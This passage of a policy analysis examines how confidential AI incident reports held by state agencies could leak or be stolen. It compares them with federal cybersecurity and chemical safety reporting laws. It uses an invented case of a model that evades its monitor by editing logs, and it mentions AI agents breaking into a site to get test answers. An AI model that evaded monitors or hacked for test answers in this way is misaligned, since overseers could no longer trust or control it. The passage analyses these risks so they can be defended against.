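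The case against sharing copies is that a requester can write to every agency that has one and needs only one of them to release it. In an invented example, five agencies each have a 2 percent chance of releasing the April report and a sixth has a 30 percent chance. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is about 37 percent. Removing the sixth agency would reduce that to about 10 percent, while removing one of the other five would reduce it only to about 35 percent. How secret a report stays therefore depends largely on the least protective agency that holds it. Extra copies also increase the risk of theft.

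The benefit of each extra copy depends on what its holder can do with it. With a copy, NIST's center can give the state technical help that the state can't easily hire. A copy with an attorney general in a fourth state adds another open-records law and another possible litigant, but probably no one who can interpret the transcripts. DIGIT may send the report to either, and New York's law doesn't require it to check first how well the recipient can protect the report.

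Removing the company's name before forwarding the report would offer limited protection. Federal experts may need to know which model was involved to reproduce its behavior, and the company may already have told them about the incident. The report would also still describe the weakness in the monitor, which is dangerous whether or not the company is named. The March notice is easier to share because it doesn't describe that weakness.

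## How reports could leak or be stolen

Exemptions and privileges protect a report only from people who ask for it, not from a hacker, an employee who copies the file, or an official who posts it by mistake. The harm from a leak or theft depends mostly on what the company wrote in the report.

### What a thief would gain

Hackers who stole the March notice would learn that a model had deceived its developer's monitor, but not how, so they couldn't repeat the deception. They could still profit by demanding payment to keep quiet or, if the developer's shares trade publicly, by betting against them before the news broke. Both opportunities end once the developer discloses the incident.

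The April report is much more valuable because it shows how to stay unnoticed inside a company with the same weakness. It would be most useful to someone who can already get in, such as an intelligence service with a stolen employee password.

The company that filed the report should have fixed its own monitor by April, so a stolen copy would mainly endanger other developers. The danger is greatest if Cal OES hasn't used the report to warn them, because they might go on using editable logs for years while four state offices hold a description of the flaw.

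Reports on other incidents would do more harm if they leaked. If hackers stole a model's weights and someone died as a result, a full report would explain where the company kept the weights, which accounts could copy them and which alarm failed. Large developers in California must publish a description of how they secure unreleased weights, but they may redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity, and an incident report could include those details. If a model helped a customer with a biological weapon, a full report might include the conversation, including the model's instructions.

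A single internal-use summary may reveal little, but someone with two years of them from every large developer could see which weaknesses each company worried about and how long it took to fix them.

An AI agent could also steal the reports. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get test answers, and a model trying to avoid its monitor could similarly use reports on how monitors fail. If someone posted the transcripts online, later models might learn from them in training unless developers filtered them out.

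### Security duties in the three laws

A report can get out through an outside attack, an insider leak or accidental publication, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. Encryption can keep a hacker who copies a database without its keys from reading the reports, but it doesn't stop a leak by an employee whose job is to read them. Limiting and logging access helps prevent that kind of leak. Neither measure helps much if an official uploads the wrong spreadsheet, so someone has to check files before they go online.

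The three state laws set only a general duty, and it covers only some of the reports:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | "All necessary precautions" | "All reasonable precautions" | "All necessary precautions" |
| Staff who may have access | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorized to know | Those with a specific need to know |
| Offices that owe the duty | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
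| Reports covered | Those related to internal use | Those related to internal use | Those related to internal use |
| Encryption rule for the agency | None | None | None |
| Limit on how long the agency keeps reports | None | None | None |
| Duty to tell a developer that its report was stolen | None | None | None |

The duty doesn't cover a report that a customer used a model to make a weapon. SB 53 sets no security standard for such a report, although it might be the most dangerous document Cal OES holds.

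"Necessary" sounds stricter than "reasonable". After a theft, a developer could argue that DIGIT must have lacked some necessary precaution, while DIGIT could reply that it had done what a sensible agency would do for the money. New York's access rule is also looser, since an office can authorize staff who don't need to see a report. But all three laws penalize developers, not agencies that lose their reports, so the difference in wording may never matter.

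The Illinois General Assembly applied the security duty to both offices that receive incident reports. California's SB 53 applies it only to Cal OES, so the state's Attorney General has no security duty under that law after Cal OES forwards a report.

The laws set no deadline for agencies to delete anything. Their retention rules apply only to companies. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for at least five years, and in Illinois it must keep its full audit report while a model is deployed and for at least five years afterward.

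Other state rules fill part of the gap. State agencies have general information-security policies and schedules for keeping records. All three states also have general breach-notice laws that bind their agencies, but those laws protect individuals' personal information, such as Social Security numbers. They wouldn't require the agency to tell the company if someone stole a report that contained only transcripts and a description of a monitor.

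If DIGIT didn't tell a company that its report had been leaked or stolen, the company might not know to change its monitoring, replace passwords and warn other developers. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to commit to notifying companies. It could model the commitment on the Department of Financial Services' existing rules, which require banks and insurers to encrypt sensitive data, dispose of what they no longer need and report breaches within 72 hours. Those rules apply to the companies the department supervises, not to the department itself.

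Cal OES calls its reporting portal secure but doesn't describe the portal's encryption or say how long the agency keeps submissions. Publishing a retention period wouldn't help attackers the way publishing every technical detail would, and developers would have reason to ask for one before attaching transcripts.

### The chemical security break-in

The closest precedent is a hack of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Its Chemical Security Assessment Tool held files that high-risk chemical plants had to submit, including their vulnerability assessments and site security plans.

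CISA (2024) told the affected companies in a letter that an intruder had access from January 23 to January 26, 2024. The intruder got in through an Ivanti Connect Secure device, which lets staff reach a network remotely, and installed a webshell, a hidden program that accepts commands over the internet. The intruder used the webshell several times over two days. Four days before the intrusion began, CISA had issued an emergency directive telling federal agencies to protect against flaws in the same product.

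CISA told the companies it had found no evidence that anyone had taken data or gotten past the Ivanti device. CISA had encrypted everything in the system, and said the keys were hidden from the kind of access the intruder had.

The Department of Homeland Security had been less reassuring in an April notice to Congress, which Senator Charles Grassley (2025) attached to a letter asking for more answers. The department said that because of "limited visibility within the antiquated" system, CISA could not rule out access or theft "with a high degree of confidence". It also said that copies of the encryption keys were stored in the same environment, although CISA reported that the intruder couldn't have seen them. The forensic work was unfinished in April and complete by June, but more analysis can't recover activity that an old system never recorded.

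A security researcher and a vendor alerted CISA to the intrusion, according to a letter from the agency's then director that Grassley also attached. The same flaws had let someone into a second system, CISA Gateway. The affected companies received their letter on June 20, nearly five months after CISA took the chemical system offline.

The files were no longer needed when the intruder got in. The submissions dated from June 2007 to July 2023, when Congress let the chemical security program lapse, and the intrusion came six months later. The system also held personal data on 506,191 people whom the government had screened for terrorist ties. CISA had no contact details for them, so it had to ask the companies to warn them.

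This case is the closest match in content to a file of detailed AI incident reports, because companies had described their own weaknesses to a government that promised to protect the information. But the department told Congress that much of the information about the plants might be public elsewhere, which wouldn't be true of transcripts from an unreleased model. The chemical archive was also far larger than anything Cal OES is likely to hold. Cal OES could keep a few dozen AI reports on a computer with no internet connection, which would have been impractical for a national system used by thousands of plants.

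### Other government breaches

Someone might steal even a bare notice of an incident to trade on it before it becomes public. In 2016, hackers stole documents from EDGAR, the system through which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), by exploiting a flaw in the part that handles test filings. Some companies had put real, unpublished earnings figures in their test filings. In a 2019 complaint, the SEC alleged that traders used the stolen documents to trade ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

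The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but didn't disclose the intrusion until September 2017, after learning that the thieves might have traded on what they took. The stolen figures were valuable for only hours or days, because the companies were about to publish them. An AI incident notice might never become public, so a thief could wait for a good moment to use it. But there will be few such notices, and most would move a share price less than an earnings surprise.

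A state agency can publish confidential records by accident, as California's Department of Justice did in June 2022. Its new online dashboard of firearms statistics also let visitors download the individual records behind the totals. An outside law firm's investigation, which the department published that November, found that the dashboard had exposed data on about 192,000 people who had applied for permits to carry concealed weapons. Visitors downloaded the data more than 2,700 times in about 12 hours. The investigators concluded that the exposure was unintentional and blamed poor training and weak oversight, among other failings.

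The task was similar to preparing Cal OES's annual summary, although the records were nothing like AI transcripts. Cal OES could repeat the error if it built its summary as a spreadsheet with the underlying entries on a hidden tab. Writing the summary as plain text, on a computer that doesn't hold the reports, would avoid most of that risk.

The best comparison for an insider leak is the case of Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. Banks must file confidential reports with the unit about suspicious transactions. Edwards sent photographs of some of these reports to a BuzzFeed News journalist, pleaded guilty in 2020 and received a six-month prison sentence in 2021. AI incident reports are also compulsory, confidential and of interest to journalists.

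Edwards claimed to be acting as a whistleblower. An official who thought nobody was acting on serious AI incidents might also see leaking as whistleblowing, so a weak duty to investigate could make leaks more likely. Leaking a bank's report is a federal crime, but none of the three AI laws makes it a crime to leak an incident report. An employee who did so could still lose their job or face prosecution under another law.

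Insiders could also leak what they remember from reports, without copying anything. A reviewer who had read six developers' reports and then left to work for one of them would know how the other five had failed. Trade-secret law limits how the reviewer could use that knowledge, but it would be hard to enforce if the reviewer used only a general sense of what doesn't work.

A receiving agency can also lose files in an attack aimed at someone else. In May 2025, a Nevada state employee looking for a system administration tool downloaded a tampered copy from a fake website. The intruder spent more than three months in the state's systems before launching ransomware on August 24, which disrupted more than 60 agencies. The state's after-action report found that the intruder had accessed more than 26,000 files but did not confirm that any had left the network. Nevada doesn't collect AI incident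 reports, but if Cal OES keeps its SB 53 reports on a network it shares with other offices, their security depends partly on employees who don't work with them.

### Retention and the number of copies

No one knows how likely a state agency is to lose a file like this, but an invented figure shows how retention and copying affect the risk. Suppose each copy of the April report has a 5 percent chance of exposure every year. The chance that it stays safe for one year is 0.95, and the chance that at least one copy gets out is:

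1 − 0.95^(number of copies × number of years)

| Copies | Kept for 2 years | Kept for 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 40% |
| Three | 26% | 79% |
| Four, as in the invented case | 34% | 87% |

The sum assumes that every copy has the same risk of a breach, that this risk stays constant from year to year, and that breaches are independent across copies and years. It also assumes that any breach exposes the whole report and that deletion removes every backup.

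Some of these assumptions make the result too high. If three states used the same remote-access product, a single flaw could expose all three copies at once. If the copies always failed together, three would be no riskier than one, and the ten-year figure would fall from 79 percent to 40. Differences in risk between agencies also lower the figure. If half of agencies had a yearly risk of 1 percent and the other half 9 percent, the average would still be 5 percent, but a randomly chosen agency would have about a 35 percent chance of losing the file within ten years, rather than 40.

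In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. This could reduce the number of copies to guard if officials in several states read a single copy on the platform, but it would add one if each state downloaded its own. Either way, a thief who broke into the platform might get every developer's reports instead of only those held by one state.

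The case for early deletion is weaker than it appears from the table, which treats every exposure as equally harmful. An unfixed weakness is most dangerous soon after the company reports it. Suppose the harm from a leak halves every year as developers repair their monitors. Deleting a single copy after two years instead of ten would then cut the chance of exposure by about three quarters, from 40 percent to 10 percent, but the expected harm by only about 23 percent. Most of the expected harm would come in the first two years, when the agency also has the most use for the report, so good security in that period matters more than a deletion date.

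Some parts of a report stay sensitive longer than others. Instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after a developer fixes its model, and an account of how a company guards its weights may stay accurate for years. Those parts are the best candidates for early deletion, or for never leaving the company. Illinois already lets developers require outside auditors to read sensitive material on site without copying it.

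Deleting reports also destroys information the state may need later. An agency that destroyed every report after two years couldn't notice in 2032 that a new failure resembled one from 2027, and lawmakers couldn't check whether anyone had acted on the earlier warning. Cal OES could avoid most of this loss by keeping a short account of what failed and why after deleting the transcripts.

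## How cybersecurity reporting protects and uses information

Federal cybersecurity law offers companies much of the protection that the state AI laws leave out. Congress passed laws in 2002, 2015 and 2022 to get companies to tell the government about weaknesses and attacks. Auditors have since checked how well the 2015 law works, which provides some evidence on whether legal protection gets the government useful information.

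### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (2002)

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 covers information that companies voluntarily share about the security of critical infrastructure, such as a utility's list of its weak points. The company sends the information to the Department of Homeland Security with a written marking that uses wording from the U.S. Code. If the department accepts the information, it becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, or PCII.

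Officials may use PCII to protect infrastructure and to investigate or prosecute crimes, but they can't release it under FOIA. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Submitting information doesn't waive any privilege. The department can share PCII with a state, which can't release it under its own open-records law. A federal employee who willfully leaks PCII can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired, according to PolicyRisk's summary. The department can still issue public warnings based on PCII if it protects the source and any proprietary details.

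The act protects the copy that the government receives, but not the submitter's own copy. In 2009 the California Court of Appeal upheld an order that Santa Clara County release a digital map, although the county had submitted the map as PCII. The court held that the act restricts governments that receive PCII, not those that submit it. Similarly, if an AI company marked the April report and sent it to Homeland Security, the act would not protect the copies in four state offices.

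The April report might not qualify anyway. The act covers systems so vital that losing them would badly damage national security, the economy or public health, and a monitor on one company's research computers doesn't fit that description well. The report would be more likely to qualify if hospitals or utilities relied on the same monitor.

Few companies used the program in its early years. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, was still urging the department to encourage wider use. Companies wanted to know what information the government needed and what it would do with that information, and they couldn't learn either from a promise of secrecy.

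### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2015 act covers shorter and more technical information. Companies can share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website, and "defensive measures" against attacks. They must first remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes sharing among companies and between companies and the government. Much of this sharing goes through Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free CISA service that passes indicators directly between organizations' computers.

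The act exempts shared indicators from federal and state open-records laws and protects companies from liability, including antitrust liability, for sharing them. Federal agencies may use the indicators only for listed purposes, mainly cybersecurity, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. The act also bars states from using them to regulate a company's lawful activity.

The main lesson of the April report might fit this law better than the full report does. The act's definition of an indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, and a model that edits the log its monitor reads arguably uses such a method. The company could send that finding to the other large developers without sharing the transcripts. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what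 AI requires but would benefit from an update, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

The act may not be in force when the invented incident happens. Its protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). According to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the February renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date, but a company deciding whether to share during a lapse couldn't have counted on that. A stopgap funding law now extends the act until December 11, 2026.

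About three dozen business groups have asked Congress to renew the cybersecurity information-sharing law for another ten years, according to *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, won't support a long renewal unless it includes an unrelated provision to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

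### The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022

CIRCIA, the 2022 law, is the closest federal model for the state AI laws because it requires companies to report events that have already happened. Covered organizations will have to report a serious cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. They will also have to preserve the relevant data and send a supplementary report if they learn something substantially new. Under a similar rule, the hypothetical company would have had to send California much of what it volunteered in April.

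These duties don't apply yet. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10. Many commenters had asked for a narrower, less burdensome rule. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and CISA tells companies that report voluntarily that they can seek PCII protection.

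The protections in CIRCIA go much further than those in any of the state AI laws. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* sets out four that matter most here:

- Reports are exempt from FOIA and from every state, local and tribal open-records law.
- Filing a report does not waive any privilege or trade-secret protection.
- No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate or penalize a company using information it obtained solely through the company's report to CISA. The exception is a government that expressly accepts such reports in place of its own.
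- No court or regulator may admit a report as evidence, and no litigant can get it through discovery. The same applies to drafts and any other record created solely to prepare the report.

Federal agencies may use the reports to identify threats and vulnerabilities, respond to specific threats of death or serious harm, and prosecute crimes arising from the reported incidents. The law also allows officials to use them when writing general cybersecurity rules.

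The underlying facts remain open to discovery. CIRCIA does not protect records the company would have created anyway, so the injured patient's lawyer could still demand the original transcripts and logs. An internal postmortem would also be discoverable if the engineers wrote it partly to fix the monitor. A careful company would therefore write a separate document for CISA and keep it apart from the postmortem.

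CIRCIA also bars people from suing a company just for filing a report, but it doesn't bar lawsuits over the incident itself, so the patient could still sue for negligence.

A company that doesn't report can lose some of this protection, but only if CISA learns of the incident from another source. CISA can then ask the company about it, and the answers get the same protection as a report. If the company doesn't answer adequately, CISA can issue a subpoena, and a regulator or prosecutor may be able to use the information CISA obtains that way.

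The law also requires CISA to review each report immediately to see whether the incident is connected to a continuing threat or vulnerability. Where applicable, CISA must quickly send anonymized warnings to organizations that can act on them. It must also develop principles for when and how to share information about vulnerabilities, and store reports under at least the federal security standard for systems of "moderate" impact. By comparison, SB 53 requires Cal OES only to "review" a report.

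Any other federal agency that receives a cyber incident report must send it to CISA within 24 hours. If a developer reported to NIST that a rogue agent had broken into another company, CISA could soon have the report too.

These protections would do little for an AI company that also reported to California. They cover what the company sends to CISA, including anything it volunteers, but not the separate notice it files with Cal OES. California would get its information directly from the company, so the limit on regulatory use wouldn't apply. A draft the company wrote for both agencies also wouldn't count as created solely for CISA. A plaintiff who couldn't get the federal report could subpoena nearly the same text from the state.

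### Did legal protection produce useful reports?

No one can judge CIRCIA's compulsory reports yet, so most of the evidence comes from the 2015 act. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Homeland Security inspector general, gives figures for AIS through 2024:

| Year | Participating organizations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
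|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65 percent from its peak, even though Congress's legal protections were in force throughout these years. The inspector general attributed the decline partly to CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep participants. But the volume of shared information collapsed because a single federal agency stopped sharing over unspecified security concerns, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues*.

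The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity company, which joined that March. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The total also probably counts many indicators twice, because it adds the two collections together and the company put more than 4 million indicators in each.

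Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* (2024) quotes an audit of AIS in 2019 and 2020, which found that the volume of indicators was rising fast but the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". CISA had too few staff to give participants the guidance and training they needed. Participants later told CISA that their main difficulty was working out which indicators mattered to their own industry, not the number of indicators. CISA has since added a score giving its opinion of each indicator so that users can filter them.

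Auditors have also reported good results. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the act had helped information sharing, and that companies had no readily available way to share threat information before it. Private participants interviewed for the inspector general's 2025 audit called AIS useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached responded, and none of the 10 were federal agencies. Organizations that had stopped paying attention to AIS were probably less likely to respond.

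CISA officials said federal agencies were reluctant to share their incident data. Fear of lawsuits can't explain much of this reluctance, because shareholders don't sue agencies and states don't fine them for poor security. Some agencies didn't want to spend staff time preparing the data for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing new to offer. AI companies would also have to spend staff time preparing data, and legal protection wouldn't reduce that work.

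If companies shared mainly because of the legal protection, sharing should have dropped when the protection lapsed. Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's impression and the two lapses were short, one lasting six weeks and the other a few days. Companies that already had agreements and software in place had little reason to dismantle them for so short a time.

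Liability may matter more for AI. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that multiple experts identified insufficient data sharing as a key challenge in using AI to defend against attacks. According to Bureaucracy Times, the experts thought uncertainty about liability was a major reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. A company comes much closer to admitting fault when it describes how its own product failed than when it shares a list of malicious websites, which rarely embarrasses it.

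Legal protection therefore seems to remove one reason for silence without giving companies much reason to write a good report. Companies also need to get something in return, such as alerts. Daniel said CISA has been sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to cuts in staff and funding. By September the agency was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies, according to Geller's *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (2026).

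To improve the reports it receives, CISA also introduced a form on November 9 that describes attacks in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of hackers' methods. If two companies use the same term for the same technique, an analyst can connect their reports. The state AI laws require a plain statement in the company's own words, which makes reports much harder to connect.

### New York's notices from banks and insurers

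New York's Department of Financial Services obtains incident reports by using its power over the companies it licenses. Its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires banks, insurers and other licensees to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. They must report ransomware in a material part of their systems, any incident reasonably likely to materially harm their operations, and any incident they have to report to another government body.

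The first notice can be brief, but a 2023 amendment requires companies to update it when they learn something material and to promptly provide information that the department requests. A company that pays an extortion demand has 24 hours to disclose the payment and 30 days to explain why it was necessary.

The department has used these notices to warn other companies. Licensed companies reported 74 ransomware attacks between January 2020 and May 2021. The department found that the attackers kept using the same few techniques, and in June 2021 it issued guidance on how to block them. Around the start of 2021, two car insurers reported that thieves were using their online quote forms to collect driver's license numbers. By mid-February the department had warned the rest of the industry, including companies that might not have noticed the thefts. An agency that receives AI incident reports would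 need to share the April report's finding about editable logs in the same way.

The department also penalizes companies over reported incidents. In November 2024, it and the state's Attorney General announced penalties totaling about $11.3 million against GEICO and Travelers after hackers stole drivers' data through the companies' quoting tools. Part 500 doesn't restrict how the department uses the information companies report, and its confidentiality clause mostly refers to exemptions in other laws. The Banking Law may protect bank records more strongly.

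New York's experience suggests that an agency can collect useful reports without promising not to punish anyone. But the department has unusual leverage because it can examine a licensee's records. In 2021 it fined a mortgage lender $1.5 million after its examiners found a breach the company hadn't reported. The RAISE Act doesn't require audits of AI developers, so DIGIT will have fewer ways to discover an unreported incident. New York's experience also can't show how much more banks would have written if the department couldn't use their reports against them.

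DIGIT could adopt part of this approach by rule, requiring developers to update their reports and answer questions. It would then receive much of the detail in the April report, but a plaintiff or the Attorney General would also have more information to request.

### California's AI cybersecurity playbook

Cal OES's cybersecurity center is due to write an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook could give California a second channel for some of the information in incident reports, with a stricter confidentiality rule than the one for those reports.

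In the text CounselStack reproduces, a rule limits threat information to approved state employees and contractors "notwithstanding any other law". Cal OES therefore could not choose to publish this information, though it probably can choose to publish an incident report.

The rule might also help Cal OES claim the absolute form of the official-information privilege, because it looks much more like a ban on disclosure than SB 53's exemption does. A plaintiff would reply that the rule doesn't mention subpoenas or discovery.

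The playbook rule doesn't restrict how the state uses the information. Lawyers in the Attorney General's office, which belongs to the cybersecurity center, are state employees and could receive approval to see a submission. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security also belong to the center, but their staff are not state employees. Applied literally, the rule would prevent the center from showing them a submission, although another part of the same law directs it to share threat information with Homeland Security.

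The hypothetical company could expect more confidentiality from a playbook channel than from the incident portal, but its warning wouldn't reach other developers. CIRCIA avoids this problem by protecting the report while requiring CISA to share an anonymized version of the lesson.

### What carries over to AI reports

A state could copy CIRCIA's duty to preserve data and its distinction between the report and the underlying records with little change. But no state could reproduce the full protection on its own, because that protection relies on Congress's power to override every state's open-records law and set rules for every court. A California law based on CIRCIA wouldn't bind New York or Illinois, and a federal court hearing a federal claim could ignore it. If even one of the three states kept its present rules, plaintiffs would send their subpoenas there.

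The argument for barring the use of reports to penalize the companies that file them is also weaker for many AI incidents. A company that reports under CIRCIA is usually the victim of an attack, and the government wants its help to catch the attacker and warn others. In the invented case nobody attacked the company, so protection from penalties would shield the party most responsible. The argument is stronger when hackers steal a model's weights, because the developer is then a victim too, even if its security was poor.

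Anonymity will protect AI developers less than it protects most companies that report to CISA, because only about six companies fit the description "a large AI developer." CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover more than 300,000 organizations, so describing one in a warning as "a water utility" reveals little about its identity.

AI incident reports should be easier to sort than the millions of indicators that AIS participants had to filter, because a state might receive only a few dozen a year and people could read them one by one. But companies can't automate their response to these reports the way they can set a firewall to block a malicious address. If a report warns that a monitor may rely on a log that the model can edit, an engineer at each company has to understand the warning and check the company's own monitor.

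CISA's duty to review reports immediately and send out anonymized warnings may be the easiest part of CIRCIA for a state to adopt, because lawmakers wouldn't have to settle whether injured people should be able to use the reports in court. The state would need to employ someone who can recognize the lesson in a report and explain it without identifying the company.

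## How chemical safety reporting protects and uses information

CISA can warn utilities about a flaw without naming the utility that reported it. Chemical safety information can rarely be shared anonymously, because firefighters and people living near a chlorine tank need to know which plant has it and how far a cloud of gas could drift. The same facts would help someone choose a target to attack. Removing the plant's name would thwart the attacker but make the information useless to residents and firefighters. The danger also lasts longer, since a plant that needs chlorine may keep a large tank of it for decades, while a software company can fix a flaw before publishing it.

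### Worst-case scenarios and the 1999 law

Much of this information goes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) through its Risk Management Program, which Congress ordered in 1990. About 12,000 facilities that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must file a plan covering their accident history, prevention measures and emergency arrangements.

The plan must also describe a worst-case accident. For a toxic gas, the company generally assumes that its largest tank empties in 10 minutes, in weather that keeps the cloud together. It then calculates how far the gas would travel before it stopped being dangerous, and how many people live within that distance.

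The first plans were due in June 1999, and EPA intended to put them online. The FBI and other security agencies objected that a searchable national list of worst-case accidents would help terrorists pick targets. EPA dropped the idea, but anyone could still have requested the whole database under FOIA and posted it.

Congress closed that route in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act (CSISSFRRA). The law required the government to assess how disclosure would affect the risk of terrorism and other crime, according to an EPA and Department of Justice fact sheet, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000). EPA separately assessed the benefits and found that disclosure would probably make accidents rarer and less severe.

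The agencies compromised. Their rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), gives each kind of reader a different kind of access to the scenarios:

| Reader | What they can see | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone online | Some of the assumptions, and whether an address might be in a danger zone | None |
| Anyone in a federal reading room | Full scenarios for up to 10 facilities a month, anywhere in the country | Government photo ID and a signature; no copying |
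| Someone who lives or works nearby | Full scenarios for every facility that could affect their local emergency planning area | Proof of home or workplace and a signature; no copying |
| Government officials and firefighters | Full scenarios, normally as electronic files | Official use only |

Visitors to a reading room may take notes. Most rooms require an appointment several days ahead so that staff can print the papers. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)* lists no room in 13 states, including Minnesota, Oregon and Virginia.

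The list of items EPA may post online shows what worried the agencies. It includes the wind speed and terrain that a company assumed, but leaves out how much gas would escape, how far it would travel and how many people it could reach.

The rule protects the collection of scenarios more than any single fact in it. An official can face criminal charges for giving the public a copy of the scenarios, but may tell residents what they contain, even in writing, as long as the information is not in the format of the plan or EPA's database. Officials also may not publish rankings of the facilities.

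The monthly limit similarly makes it hard to compare targets but does little to stop someone from studying one. At 10 facilities a month, one person would need 100 years to read the scenarios for all 12,000, while someone who has already chosen a plant needs only one visit. The limit also hinders journalists who want to find out which companies put the most people at risk.

### Public access since 2024

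The rest of each plan is public by law, as EPA's *Accessing RMP Data* confirms. But EPA kept the whole database off its website for most of the two decades after the September 11, 2001, attacks, although Congress had restricted only the scenarios. Anyone who wanted to know about a plant's past accidents had to visit a reading room, ask a state or local official, or file a FOIA request.

Since then, EPA has reversed its policy repeatedly. In January 2017 it required facilities to give hazard information to anyone who asked, then withdrew that requirement in 2019. A 2024 rule restored it for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility, which covers 90 percent of the worst-case distances for toxic releases. Facilities have until May 2027, three years after the rule took effect, to comply, so none has yet had to answer a request under it.

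EPA also launched an online search tool in March 2024. It left out the worst-case scenarios but showed each facility's accidents, including their causes and any later safety changes, according to a letter from the environmental health coalition Coming Clean (2025). Jacobin's *Trump's EPA Has Made It Harder to Track Toxic Chemical Plants* (2025) reports that EPA took the tool down in April 2025 after chemical industry lobbyists demanded it. Independent researchers have since rebuilt the search function and map from EPA data, according to Coming Clean. People can still look up plants this way, but residents who check only EPA's website won't find the tool.

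Ten months after removing the tool, EPA proposed to bring back a weaker version. Under its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the tool would have no map, and people could search only by county or facility name. Facilities would no longer have to answer requests for information themselves. EPA estimated that dropping the 2024 duties to provide information would save about $12.7 million a year, or roughly $1,000 per facility. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors environmental data, called the cost of providing the information negligible compared with the facilities' revenues.

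EPA also asked for comments on taking the tool offline permanently. In 2022, it had acknowledged that withholding the data might violate FOIA's requirement that agencies post frequently requested records.

The proposal was still not final in late September 2026, according to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. For now, EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* lists the reading rooms, the address checker and FOIA requests as the public's options.

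### How strong is the security argument?

A Justice Department assessment from 2000 found that gathering public facts in one place helps criminals identify targets. EPA relied on that assessment in 2019 when it warned that disclosure could help terrorists in "selecting targets and/or increase the severity of an attack" (quoted in Jones Day, *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History*, 2025). The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, also argued in a comment on the latest proposal that too much transparency can undermine security.

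One successful attack on a chemical plant could kill far more people than accidents do. In 2003, federal auditors reported that 123 plants each had more than a million people in the zone a worst-case gas release could reach, though the wind would carry gas over only part of that zone. By Earthjustice's count of company reports, accidents at covered facilities have killed 113 people since 2004.

Attacks have been rare. EPA cites a 2021 study that found 84 deliberate incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries. Excluding transport and pipelines, the study's database recorded no terrorist attack on a North American plant since the 1970s. EPA also said it knew of no new data linking the release of sensitive plan information to crime.

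This record can't show whether posting the worst-case scenarios would be safe, because the government has restricted them since 1999. It better supports publishing chemical names and accident histories, which people could already get through FOIA.

Companies may also cite security to avoid criticism. After a 2008 explosion killed two workers at a Bayer plant in Institute, West Virginia, the company invoked a federal port security law to limit what investigators could publish. Its chief executive told Congress the next year that Bayer had also wanted to avoid bad publicity and public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. If an agency lets companies decide what is sensitive, some will probably include information that is only embarrassing.

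### Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a separate federal program that began in 2007, dealt with deliberate attacks. Companies with more than a set amount of certain chemicals had to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. If the department judged a plant high-risk, the company had to assess the plant's weaknesses and submit a plan for protecting it. The program covered about 3,200 high-risk plants when it lapsed.

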